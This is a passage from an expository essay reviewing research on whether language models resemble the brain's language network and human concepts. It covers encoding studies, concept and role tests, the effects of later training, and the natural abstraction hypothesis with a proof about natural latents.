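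Researchers compared how well models fit the brain with two kinds of linguistic ability. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, which is enough to detect the error in "The keys to the cabinet is on the table." Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to understand and deal with the world, which also takes knowledge and reasoning. For example, "The keys ate the cabinet" is grammatical, but recognizing that it makes no sense requires knowing that keys can't eat.

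The researchers measured formal competence with two collections of grammar tests. One, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single respect, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. They measured functional competence with six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, social situations, everyday physics and common sense.

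The brain fit stayed at its starting level for the first 128 million tokens or so, rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion, and then levelled off. The grammar scores followed a similar course. Knowledge and reasoning developed later and were still improving at the end of training. Grammar scores therefore predicted the brain fit significantly better than the functional scores did. (This comparison left out the three smallest models, which couldn't beat chance on many of the functional questions.)

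The timing is suggestive, but anything else a model learns early and quickly would also correlate with the brain fit. The meanings of common words are an obvious candidate, and the researchers did not test them separately. The conclusion that formal competence "actively drives" the fit is therefore too strong. The comparison shows that the models acquire most of what they share with the language network before they get good at answering questions about the world.

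AlKhamissi and colleagues see further support in their results from untrained models. These models fit brain activity about half as well as trained models did, and they scored above chance on tests of grammar but not on tests of knowledge.

This is weak support if untrained models' scores come mostly from position and word rate, as Hadidi and colleagues found. Here too, an untrained transformer fitted the brain better when it added a fixed vector for each word position than when it encoded position in another way.

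The same checkpoints bear on the claim that brains and models share the goal of predicting words. Up to about 2 billion tokens, models that predicted words better also fitted the brain better. After that, the correlation faded. Other researchers have found that language models become better than people at predicting the next token, and AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that past this point the models pick up statistical regularities that people don't use. As evidence, they cite the reading times of 180 people. In the larger models, late in training, checkpoints that fitted the brain better tended to fit reading times worse. Alternatively, the correlation may have faded because the brain fit had levelled off, leaving little variation to correlate with anything.

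Larger models didn't match the brain better either. To compare models fairly, the researchers took the same number of units from each, selected with the test neuroscientists use to locate a person's language network. With this control, the average fit declined slightly from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 6.9-billion-parameter one. This suggests that much of what makes recent models more capable does not improve their match with the language network.

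### Why a match to the language network may say little about thought

The language network responds strongly to sentences but not to arithmetic or music. AlKhamissi and colleagues also cite studies of people with brain damage confined to language areas, who lost much of their language but could still do mathematics, reason about causes and work out what other people were thinking. Much of human thought therefore seems to happen outside the language network.

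When a person reads that a neighbour has lost her job, the language network helps work out what the sentence means. Whether the reader believes it, what they infer about the neighbour's finances and whether they offer to help probably depend largely on other brain areas. A model could closely match the language network and have nothing like the processes in those other areas. This is a problem for the argument's later premises, which are about concepts and values.

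Researchers could in principle compare models with those other areas, such as the multiple demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult problems, and the areas people use to think about other minds. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't try because the sentences in the public datasets don't reliably engage these areas, so the responses vary too much between people. Most experiments on the multiple demand network also record one response to a whole block of problems, but an encoding model needs a response to each problem. The team expects that a model's fit to this network would follow its functional competence more closely than its grammar, but nobody has the data to check.

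However, language models also predict activity outside the language network. Many encoding studies cover the whole cortex, and Fodor and colleagues found information about sentences in areas well outside that network. The limitation applies most directly to studies that select the language network in advance, such as those of Schrimpf and AlKhamissi.

### Word meaning and sentence structure

Within the language network, the fit seems to come mostly from the meanings of individual words rather than from the way a sentence combines them. To test this, researchers recorded people's brain activity as they read normal sentences, then gave GPT2-xl altered versions of the same sentences. If an alteration barely lowers the brain score, the information it destroyed can't have contributed much. Scrambling the word order lowered the score only modestly. Removing content words such as nouns and verbs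 lowered it far more than removing function words such as "the" and "of".

This result comes from the passage-reading recordings that Hadidi and colleagues considered unsuitable for deciding which linguistic features matter. But it agrees with Feghhi and colleagues' finding that fixed word embeddings, plus sentence length and position, accounted for most of GPT2-xl's ability to predict brain activity. It is also compatible with the Pythia results, because those compared grammar with knowledge and reasoning, not with word meaning.

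Ordinary sentences are a poor test of whether a model represents sentence structure. Two sentences that describe different events nearly always contain different words, so a model can tell them apart without representing who did what to whom. Fodor and colleagues therefore wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18, using mostly the same words within each group. One group began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some of its variants swap the nouns, so that the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

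Thirty people read each sentence, usually four times, in a powerful 7-tesla fMRI scanner. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis to compare the brain's responses with several ways of representing a sentence:

- The simplest averages the fixed embeddings of the words and ignores their order.
- Five transformers each turn the sentence into a single embedding, and the researchers averaged the five resulting correlations.
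- A graph of the sentence's meaning records how its parts relate to one another.
- A role-based model sorts the words into eight roles, such as the one who acts and the thing acted upon, and averages the word embeddings within each role. It then compares two sentences role by role.

Every method correlated positively with the brain across all 5,778 sentence pairs, but the results were quite different for the 918 controlled pairs, which are those within the groups. The table also shows how well each method matched the judgments of 502 other people, who rated online how similar the sentences were in meaning.

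| Method | Correlation with the brain | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged words | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Role-based model | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| Human ratings | close to 0 | – |

Averaging the words makes a sentence and its swapped version look nearly identical, but the brain's responses to the two were less alike than their shared words would suggest. A method that ranks such pairs among the most similar, when they rank lower in the brain data, can end up negatively correlated with that data. The transformers had the same problem to a lesser degree. Fodor and colleagues had registered in advance their prediction that the role-based model would do best and the averaged words worst.

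The last row of the table shows that human ratings also matched the brain poorly, which makes the result much harder to interpret. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because the raters agreed closely with one another. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed too much, since the raters compared two sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read one at a time. That may be right. But if people's own judgments of meaning match the recordings no better than this, a score near zero is weak evidence that a transformer represents meaning differently from humans.

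Despite these results, a transformer can evidently contain information about who did what in a sentence. Fodor and colleagues used GPT-4, itself a transformer, to assign the roles in the role-based model. When they asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.838 on the controlled pairs, better than any method in the table. The difference from the brain lies in how much weight this information gets when the model compresses a sentence into one embedding. This fits the first section's distinction between sharing information and organising it in the same way.

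One of the paper's reviewers at the journal *eLife* pointed out that the structure-based methods did best in the visual cortex, and that their correlations elsewhere shrank once the researchers controlled for activity in visual areas, although the order of the four methods stayed the same. Some of the effect might therefore come from how the sentences look on a screen. The reviewer also noted that a transformer beat every other method on the full set of pairs. Transformers may therefore still be the better model of the brain for the kinds of sentences people usually encounter.

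### Where predictions fail

Fodor and colleagues chose in advance which difference to look for. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for differences by examining where the model's predictions failed. They used GPT-2 XL to predict MEG recordings of people reading two chapters of a Harry Potter book, and of one person listening to stories from The Moth, a storytelling show. They then selected the 100 sentences with the worst predictions and the 100 with the best.

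To find out how the two groups differed, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 read samples and propose hypotheses, which a second language model checked on held-out sentences. In the Harry Potter data, the badly predicted sentences tended to have more emotional intensity, conflict and body language. The researchers sorted the leading hypotheses into two themes: social and emotional understanding, and physical common sense.

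The evidence for physical common sense is weaker than the evidence for emotion. It came mainly from a hypothesis about characters interacting with their surroundings, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Another hypothesis, that the badly predicted sentences had complex grammar, tied for first place and would fit fairly well with Fodor and colleagues' results, but it didn't become one of the themes. In the Moth data, only one of the top ten hypotheses was significant, and it concerned fiction and exaggeration.

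The errors are also hard to interpret, because a model might understand an emotional sentence well and still fail to predict how a reader's brain responds to it. A tense scene may move or alarm the reader, and no description of the text could fully predict that reaction. Strong responses also tend to produce large errors under the measure that Zhou and colleagues used, the squared difference between predicted and actual activity.

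Zhou and colleagues tried to settle this by training one version of GPT-2 XL further on about 33,000 questions about people's feelings and social situations, and another on about 16,000 questions about everyday physical tasks. Both versions predicted the Harry Potter recordings better than the original did at most sensors, roughly 50 to 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. The social training helped more with words that human annotators had marked as social, and the physical training helped more with physical ones. Neither version was noticeably better than the original at predicting text. The improvements on the recordings are the best evidence in the paper that the original model lacked relevant knowledge, since training a model on social situations wouldn't make a reader's private reactions more predictable.

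The two question sets, Social IQa and PIQA, are also among the six that AlKhamissi and colleagues used to measure functional competence. In their study, progress on such questions was only weakly related to how well the models matched the brain's language network. Zhou and colleagues recorded from the whole head, so the improved match may have come from areas outside that network, as AlKhamissi and colleagues would expect. But the studies' models and measurements also differ in many other ways.

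The gaps may also have closed in newer models. GPT-2 XL appeared in 2019, and the researchers repeated only some of the analyses with a newer model, Llama-2. All of the texts were stories. The method can only detect information that the recordings contain and the model lacks, so it would miss anything a model represents that has no counterpart in the brain.

### Removing the match on purpose

If what brains and models share matters to the model, removing it should do some harm. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, which introduced the brain-misaligned BERT described earlier, also tested what else such a model loses. The experiment used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and fMRI recordings of eight people reading Harry Potter and six reading stories from The Moth.

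They gave each model two tasks at once. One was its usual word prediction. For the other, they attached a simple linear readout that tried to predict the fMRI recordings from the model's embeddings. The training minimised a combined loss,

L = 0.1 × L(language) + 10 × L(brain)

where L(brain) is lower the better the readout does. Between the readout and the model, however, they reversed the direction of the corrections. The readout kept learning to predict the brain, while the model learned to change its embeddings so that the readout would fail. L(brain) uses the *squared* correlation, which closes a loophole. Without the square, the model could drive the correlation to −1, and its embeddings would then be as informative about the brain as ever.

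The comparison model was trained the same way, but with the fMRI images in shuffled order. This training caused the same disruption, but there was no real link between text and brain for the model to unlearn. The researchers then tested both models on a benchmark of more than 200 datasets, covering phenomena such as subject–verb agreement, word senses and how sentences in a text relate. For every dataset, they trained a small classifier on each model's embeddings, then counted how often one model did significantly better than the other.

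Overall, the models that had kept their brain fit did better more often than the models trained to lose it. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama, just short of significance for GPT-2 with the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055), and inconsistent for GPT-2 with the Moth data, where the training had removed less of the fit. The losses were clearest in grammar and meaning, but the difference was not significant in any single area of language when averaged across all the models and recordings.

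The paper concludes that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but the experiment only supports the narrower claim that erasing information that predicts brain responses harms that competence. Information that predicts the brain's response to a sentence is bound to include information about its words and grammar, so erasing it will probably damage what the model represents about them. The shuffled comparison controls for the training procedure, but not for the loss of useful information. A better control would erase an equal amount of linguistic information that does *not* help to predict the brain's response. If that did less harm, the information that does predict the response would be especially important for linguistic competence.

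The researchers also tried the opposite, which they call brain-tuning. They left out the reversal, so that the model learned to predict the recordings better. The brain-tuned models beat the comparison models in every setting, mostly on grammar and meaning. They also did better than the original models, which had none of this training, in most settings, but worse in some. A model may therefore learn a little about language from brain recordings that it hadn't learned from text, or the recordings may at least prevent some of the damage that further training does.

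*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* also mentions that some researchers hope brain-aligned models will be safer and more trustworthy, but its experiments don't test this. The benchmark measures what a classifier can extract about sentences from a model's embeddings, and a model could improve on all 200 datasets without treating people any differently.

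## Do models trained on text form humanlike concepts?

Premise 4 of the argument is that language models have human concepts. Psychologists have long tested people's concepts through behaviour, and researchers can now give many of the same tests to language models.

### Four tests of a shared concept

A person who has the concept of a bird can group robins with penguins and leave out butterflies, so one test of whether a model has the concept is whether it sorts the same cases in the same way. People disagree about borderline cases, so a model passes if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

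People also find a robin more similar to a sparrow than to a penguin. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, a judgment psychologists call typicality. A model could correctly tell birds from other animals and still treat every bird as an equally good example.

Concepts also support inferences. People who are told that an unfamiliar animal is a bird expect it to have feathers, lay eggs and probably fly. These expectations depend on more than how common a property is. Most people accept "Ducks lay eggs", although male ducks don't, because people see egg-laying as part of what ducks are. Having a radio seems less essential to a car, even if most cars have one. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), all twelve models rated properties like egg-laying as more characteristic than properties like having a radio, and nine ranked the types of property much as people do.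 In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between these two types disappeared when the researchers controlled for how common the model rated each property, so its ratings may mostly reflect frequency.

Inferences in conversation seem harder for language models. If a friend says "Guess what, our parrot flew today!", a listener infers that the parrot doesn't usually fly. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that people infer how typical an event is from common sense, emphasis and snark. In most of the experiments, language models lacked the common-sense knowledge of what is typical and struggled to follow these cues.

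Finally, a concept should remain stable across contexts and unusual cases. In a story set on a farm, "bird" probably refers to a chicken, but reading it that way doesn't change a reader's idea of what a bird is. A penguin is still a bird and a paper aeroplane isn't, even though only the aeroplane can fly. *LECAT* (2026), a framework for testing how models learn categories, covers part of this by checking whether a model applies what it has learned to new instances and only in suitable contexts.

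### Concepts from definitions

The strongest evidence for humanlike concepts comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave a model a few definitions, each followed by the word it defines, and then a new definition without its word. Given "Earth's natural satellite", for example, the model should produce "moon". They used definitions rather than single words as input because many words are ambiguous ("bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment). They treated the internal state from which the model produces the word as its representation of the concept.

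Most of the experiments used a version of Llama 3 70B trained only on next-token prediction, and everyday objects from a database called THINGS. The model was given a definition and had to produce the word it described. After seeing one example of a definition paired with its word, it produced exactly the right word about 80% of the time, and after 24 examples, 89%. The researchers also tried to mislead it by including the test definition among the examples with a wrong label, such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly produced the right word.

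The representations were also fairly stable as the number of examples increased. In a representational similarity analysis, the pattern of similarities among the model's object representations after one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after 120. After 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97.

The researchers compared the model with three kinds of human data: similarity ratings of word pairs, judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out, and human-labelled categories such as animals and food. The table also includes fixed word embeddings from FastText and word-sense embeddings for comparison.

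| Comparison with people | Llama 3 70B | FastText | Sense vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of word pairs (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Odd one out (accuracy) | 52% | 43% | 50% |
| Sorting into categories (accuracy) | 91% | 78% | 85% |

On the odd-one-out task, guessing would be right 33% of the time, and inconsistency in people's choices limits any model to about 68%. The model did worst when people had relied on colour or texture. It also predicted how people rate things on particular features, such as how fast animals are. The correlation with human ratings exceeded 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature, with a median of 0.82.

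In their last experiment, Xu and colleagues used the same representations to predict fMRI recordings of three people looking at pictures of the objects. The predictions were better than chance in much of the visual cortex, particularly in areas that respond to categories such as faces and places. The participants saw pictures and the model received only text, so the match can't come from shared wording. In early visual areas, an embedding built from people's similarity judgments explained more of the activity than the model's representations did.

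The definitions helped the model, though, because a definition of a robin will usually say that it is a bird, which makes sorting much easier. FastText had only the word. The study is therefore better evidence that next-token prediction teaches a model to build a humanlike concept from a description than that the model represents the concept whenever the word appears. Xu and colleagues note that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

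### The same concept in sentences and pictures

Most encoding studies use language alone, so they can't easily separate a concept from the words that express it. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used existing fMRI recordings of 17 people who had thought about 180 concepts, from "bird" to "willingly". Each concept appeared in sentences, in pictures and in word clouds, where related words surround the concept word. The researchers looked for voxels that respond to a concept in the same way however it appears, and measured this as

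C = ⅓ [r(S, P) + r(S, W) + r(W, P)]

where S, P and W list a voxel's average responses to the 180 concepts in sentences, pictures and word clouds, and r is the correlation between two lists. A voxel that responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats will tend to score high. If its three correlations are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, C is 0.2.

Consistent voxels clustered in three regions of the left hemisphere: one mainly in the temporal lobe, one in the lower frontal lobe, and one among areas involved in vision. The researchers then built encoding models from 15 language models, some trained only on text and some on images too. The encoding models predicted activity better in more consistent areas, even where those areas responded only weakly to language. This partly answers the worry that a match with the language network is little evidence about the rest of thought.

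One weakness of the experiment is that the concept word itself was on the screen in all three formats, including next to the pictures. A voxel could therefore score high for consistency by responding to the printed word, or by responding more to concrete words than to abstract ones, which is much less than representing a specific concept such as bird. Noise in a voxel also lowers both its consistency and the accuracy of any encoding model, so noise alone could produce some of the correlation between the two. Ryskina and colleagues suggest only that language models *might* represent meaning independent of format, which seems about right.

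### Categories without the finer distinctions

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used data from classic 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how well items such as "robin" or "chair" fit categories such as "bird" or "furniture". They combined three datasets into a list of 1,049 items in 34 categories and tested the embeddings of more than 40 models.

For the sorting test, the researchers used the k-means algorithm to group the items by how close their embeddings were, then compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT scored 0.60, slightly better than many next-token models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well as current models, so sorting items roughly as people do doesn't require a large language model.

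The models matched people's judgments of typicality much less well. If a model represents robins as more typical birds than penguins, its embedding of "bird" should be closer to its embedding of "robin" than to its embedding of "penguin". Closeness correlated with people's typicality ratings at 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most next-token models. These figures come from the input embeddings, before the model has processed any context, but the correlations were even lower in the layers that separated the categories best.

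Shani and colleagues think that models compress information more aggressively than people do. They score a set of groups by

L = I(X; C) + β × D

where lower is better. I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For eight animals in two equal groups, it is 1 bit, because identifying an animal takes 3 bits without knowing its group and 2 bits with it. D is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, and β sets its weight. Merging groups lowers I but usually raises D, so a good score needs few groups with similar members. The groups from the models' embeddings always scored better than the human categories. In the paper's interpretation, models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep less tidy categories because these help with flexible reasoning.

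The comparison favors the k-means algorithm, though, because it looks for the groups with the smallest D, which is part of the score. People formed their categories for other purposes, so those categories will usually score worse. The result is therefore little evidence of how a model uses its categories. The weak typicality correlations are better evidence that models and people differ, because they don't depend on this scoring.

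They still seem to conflict with the success of Xu and colleagues, who also used next-token models. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. A definition and a few examples indicate which meaning is relevant and what kind of answer should follow, while an isolated word could be the start of almost anything. A next-token model has to allow for all those continuations, so it may be able to use the fact that robins are typical birds even if its embeddings of "robin" and "bird" aren't close.

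### Who did what to whom

People also combine concepts. To understand "The lawyer saved the author", they have to work out who saved whom. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested whether language models' embeddings capture this, using 94 such sentences. They compared each sentence with a passive version that keeps the meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that swaps the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). The 117 people whose ratings they analysed judged the passive version more similar to the original, but in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the swapped version had the more similar embedding.

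An overall similarity score could miss information held in a small part of the embedding. In another experiment, the researchers wrote 1,200 sentences using twelve grammatical structures, such as "It was the milk that the man gave the woman". They trained classifiers to tell from the embeddings of two sentences whether the giver and receiver were the same in both or reversed. They trained on ten of the structures and tested on the other two, so that memorising the word order of particular structures wouldn't help. Most classifiers were less than 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result came from a layer of GPT-2, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to almost 100%, depending on which structures the researchers held out.

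The information was much easier to find in BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how much each word's embedding draws on the other words. A classifier using a single attention head was right 79% of the time. In this head, the verb's embedding drew more on the giver than on the receiver in most of the sentence structures, regardless of which was the grammatical subject. BERT can therefore identify who did what, but this information has little influence on its sentence embeddings. The researchers didn't run this test on the next-token models because it requires a model in which words can draw on later words.

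Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, did test next-token models, though only small ones that they trained on Wikipedia. They froze the trained layers and taught the models to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking the right words in a sentence, adjusting only the input embeddings and a simple readout. The largest model scored 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. An untrained model of the same size scored 26 with the same adjustments, and the trained model scored 66 when the researchers could adjust every layer. Next-token training therefore provided nearly half of the improvement from 26 to 66. But a model can often guess the answer in ordinary sentences because only one candidate is plausible. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", for example, only the dog could have taken the walk. Denning and colleagues' test is stricter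 because it used sentences in which either participant could plausibly have acted.

### Why behaviour and internal organisation can differ

A model can correctly answer questions about who did what to whom even if these roles hardly affect the overall similarity of its embeddings. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, 3 or −3 for active or passive and 1 or −1 for which animal threw the punch. "The tiger punched the panther" would be (3, 1), its passive version (−3, 1) and the version with the animals swapped (3, −1). The original is 6 away from the passive version, which has the same meaning, but only 2 away from the swapped version, which has the opposite meaning. A later part of the model could still use the second number to answer every question about roles correctly.

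*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real network with this property. Researchers trained it to detect two features of its input, an easy one that needs only a weighted sum and a hard one that needs a more complicated calculation. The network made no mistakes on either feature when tested on new data. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. Although the network could do both tasks, representational similarity analysis made it look very similar to a network trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

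Part of the reason is that the network learned the easy feature earlier. Networks can also calculate a complicated feature in several ways that produce different patterns, so two networks can do the same hard task and look different. The similarity measure can therefore miss what two systems have in common, and it can also exaggerate how similar they are. In one comparison, networks trained on hard tasks resembled networks trained on easier tasks more than they resembled each other.

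This may explain why roles have little effect on overall similarity in the role experiments, but it doesn't fully explain why the classifiers did so poorly, since a linear classifier would easily find the second number in the example. The embeddings may encode roles in a more complicated way. The models may also handle unusual structures badly.

Denning and colleagues' comparison with people is also imperfect, because it compares people's deliberate judgments with models' internal states. In Fodor and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of similar sentences hardly matched brain activity either. Asking the models directly would be fairer in one respect, but a model might answer correctly by relying on familiar phrasings. Editing the model's internal representation of roles would be a better test.

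### Newer models

Many of the models in these experiments are several years old. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract concepts such as justice. They repeated an experiment in which people list whatever comes to mind for a word. For "art", someone might list a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: things one senses or does, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. They checked whether models and people gave each kind of answer for the same words.

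No model's answers correlated with people's above 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Claude Opus 4.6 gave verbal associations more often than people did (48% of the time, compared with 26%) and mentioned inner states less often (14%, compared with 32%). The models resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. The human answers came from German speakers, while the models saw English translations, but the highest correlation in a second experiment, with different words and participants, was almost the same (0.37, with a ceiling of 0.92).

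The same models did far better when the researchers asked them to rate how strongly words relate to 14 dimensions, such as emotion, colour and morality. The best model reached 0.76, against a ceiling of 0.87, and larger models did better. For the 93 words in both tasks, models reached 78% of the ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. They can evidently rate justice as involving feelings, but they rarely mention feelings unprompted.

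Chlapanis and colleagues also analyzed two small Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which break embeddings into many features, with only a few active at a time. Some features tracked human ratings of dimensions such as emotion and sociality. When the researchers strengthened the feature for social content, the share of social answers rose by 15 percentage points. The information is therefore present and can affect what the model writes, but the model doesn't use it as people do.

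*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found a similar unevenness when five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words. Larger models were generally closer to people, but not equally on all ten dimensions, and size explained only about 16% of the variation in similarity.

### How later training affects concepts

Next-token prediction is only the first stage of training for the systems most people use. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and often on tasks with checkable solutions. Xu et al. and Denning et al. excluded models with this later training to study what word prediction achieves by itself, so their results may not apply to deployed chatbots.

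*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models on questions such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car. The study used 35,000 answers per model to work out how each model relates 128 objects, then compared the results with human judgments. Training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a humanlike pattern, ahead of any measure of model size. In the few model families with checkpoints from each stage, the match improved after training on example answers and on preferences, but training on tasks with checkable answers had little effect. Some open models with much lower benchmark scores than GPT-5.4 matched people better, so general ability alone does not ensure a humanlike pattern.

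*The Grounding Gap* found the opposite. In its listing task, two models resembled people more before any later training than after it (0.41 against 0.37 for Gemma 3 4B, and 0.45 against 0.36 for Qwen3 8B). The two studies' tasks score different things, and neither result cleanly separates a change in concepts from a change in how the model responds. A model trained only on next-token prediction may not recognise that it should answer a question, and its stray answers would make its concepts look less humanlike than they are. In the listing task, the researchers had to show these models three worked examples, which can steer their answers. Training on images as well as text didn't make models more humanlike in either study, even though text-trained models have trouble with colour and texture.

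Comparing a model's internals before and after later training avoids some of these problems. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) does this with Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for both models and shows how strongly each model uses them. An earlier form of the method had suggested that thousands of features existed only in the chat version, but most of these turned out to be in the original model too.

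The features that really were new responded to false information, personal questions put to the model, and different kinds of requests that it should refuse. In this small model, later training seems to have kept most of the concepts learned from text and added some about how to treat a user's request. A test of how a model sorts birds or compares lions with cars wouldn't detect those additions, but they affect what a deployed system does.

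## Would different minds arrive at the same concepts?

Language models trained on text sort things into categories roughly as people do, although they often miss the finer distinctions. Concepts such as dog, chair and temperature may be so useful that almost any good learner would develop them, or the models may have picked them up from human writers. If usefulness explains the similarity, future AI systems will probably have these concepts too, even with very different training. There is less reason to expect that if the models copied them from people.

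### Three claims in the natural abstraction hypothesis

The more optimistic view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, whose main advocate is the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. His *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* describes abstraction as a summary of whatever information in one part of the world is relevant far away. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, points out that listing the position and velocity of every atom in a wheel would take more than 10²⁶ numbers. A driver needs only a few, such as the wheel's size and how fast it turns.

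The hypothesis combines three claims:

1. The world permits compact summaries of what matters at a distance.
2. Many kinds of learners find these summaries.
3. The summaries are mostly the concepts that people already use.

The argument that compact summaries exist comes largely from physics. Wentworth's research update *The Plan* (2025) explains that in a sealed box of gas, every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision made an error ten times larger, an initial error of one part in 10²⁰ would ruin the prediction after twenty collisions. A molecule of air has billions of collisions a second. Even a superintelligent observer couldn't measure the starting state perfectly, so very soon only its total energy still helps to predict the gas. This is true for any observer, though it depends on the timescale. Someone predicting the next trillionth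 of a second would need the details of the starting state.

Limited memory gives learners a reason to find such summaries. An observer who can't store everything, and doesn't know in advance what they will have to predict, should keep whatever will still matter later. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an essay from Wentworth's research programme, makes this argument but acknowledges that it doesn't account for the concept of a dog. The general facts about dogs include their genome, which takes up about 1.2 gigabytes. Nobody memorises it or could work it out by looking at dogs, and the essay doesn't explain why people still find the concept useful.

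The same essay argues from word learning that people share a stock of concepts before they have words for them. A one-megabyte image is a string of eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. A learner who took seriously every possible way of dividing them into dogs and non-dogs would need a label for nearly every image. But people usually grasp what "dog" means after someone has pointed out one to five dogs. So they must already have noticed a fairly small number of things that a word might refer to, and different people must have noticed roughly the same ones. This is good evidence about people but weaker evidence about other minds, because people also share a type of brain, the same senses and much the same needs.

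### Natural latents

Two minds could agree on every prediction and still think in completely different terms. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a big, complicated neural network. They would offer the same odds on any bet, but Alice might find nothing inside Bob's network that corresponds to the die's bias.

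The die's bias is a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain the data but that isn't observed directly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when Alice can be certain that her latent is recoverable from Bob's, whatever Bob's is. A latent Λ is natural over two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

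Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means the parts are independent once we know Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means we can recover Λ from either part alone.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates this with an art project. Alice draws green and purple lines on a sheet and sends Bob a copy of only the green ones. Bob then adds his own purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures because both pictures contain them (redundancy) and nothing else connects the two (mediation). Alice's complete picture would satisfy only mediation, since nobody could reconstruct her purple lines from Bob's sheet. A single green line would satisfy only redundancy, because the pictures share other green lines.

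The central theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation fixes the value of any variable that satisfies redundancy. If the variables take separate values rather than varying continuously, the proof takes only a few lines. Let M satisfy mediation and R satisfy redundancy. Pick a value m of M and a value r of R, and let

p = P(R = r | M = m)

Since f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal R, the probability that R equals r is the probability that both functions equal r at once. Given M = m, the two parts are independent, so that probability is a product:

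p = P(f₁(X₁) = r | m) × P(f₂(X₂) = r | m) = p × p

The only numbers equal to their own square are 0 and 1. Anyone who knows M therefore knows for certain whether R equals r. This holds for every r, so M determines R.

Suppose that Alice's latent is natural and that Bob's satisfies mediation. Because Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, Bob's determines it, and she could in principle compute hers from his. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information even if Alice and Bob represent it differently.

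Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because the two parts are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's latent would then have to be recoverable from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be recoverable from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Redundancy rarely holds exactly. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely.

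The bias satisfies mediation exactly, since once Carol knows it, she can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. The winning side of the first batch satisfies redundancy only approximately. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, heads will almost certainly win both batches, but if it lands heads 51% of the time, the two batches will have the same winner only about 60% of the time.

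One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. The figure is this low because a thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. About 6% of possible biases are that close to one half, and for those the winner is close to a toss-up, with about one bit of uncertainty, so the average is roughly 6% of one bit, or 0.06 bits.

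The approximate version of the theorem allows for errors in both conditions:

uncertainty about R given M ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

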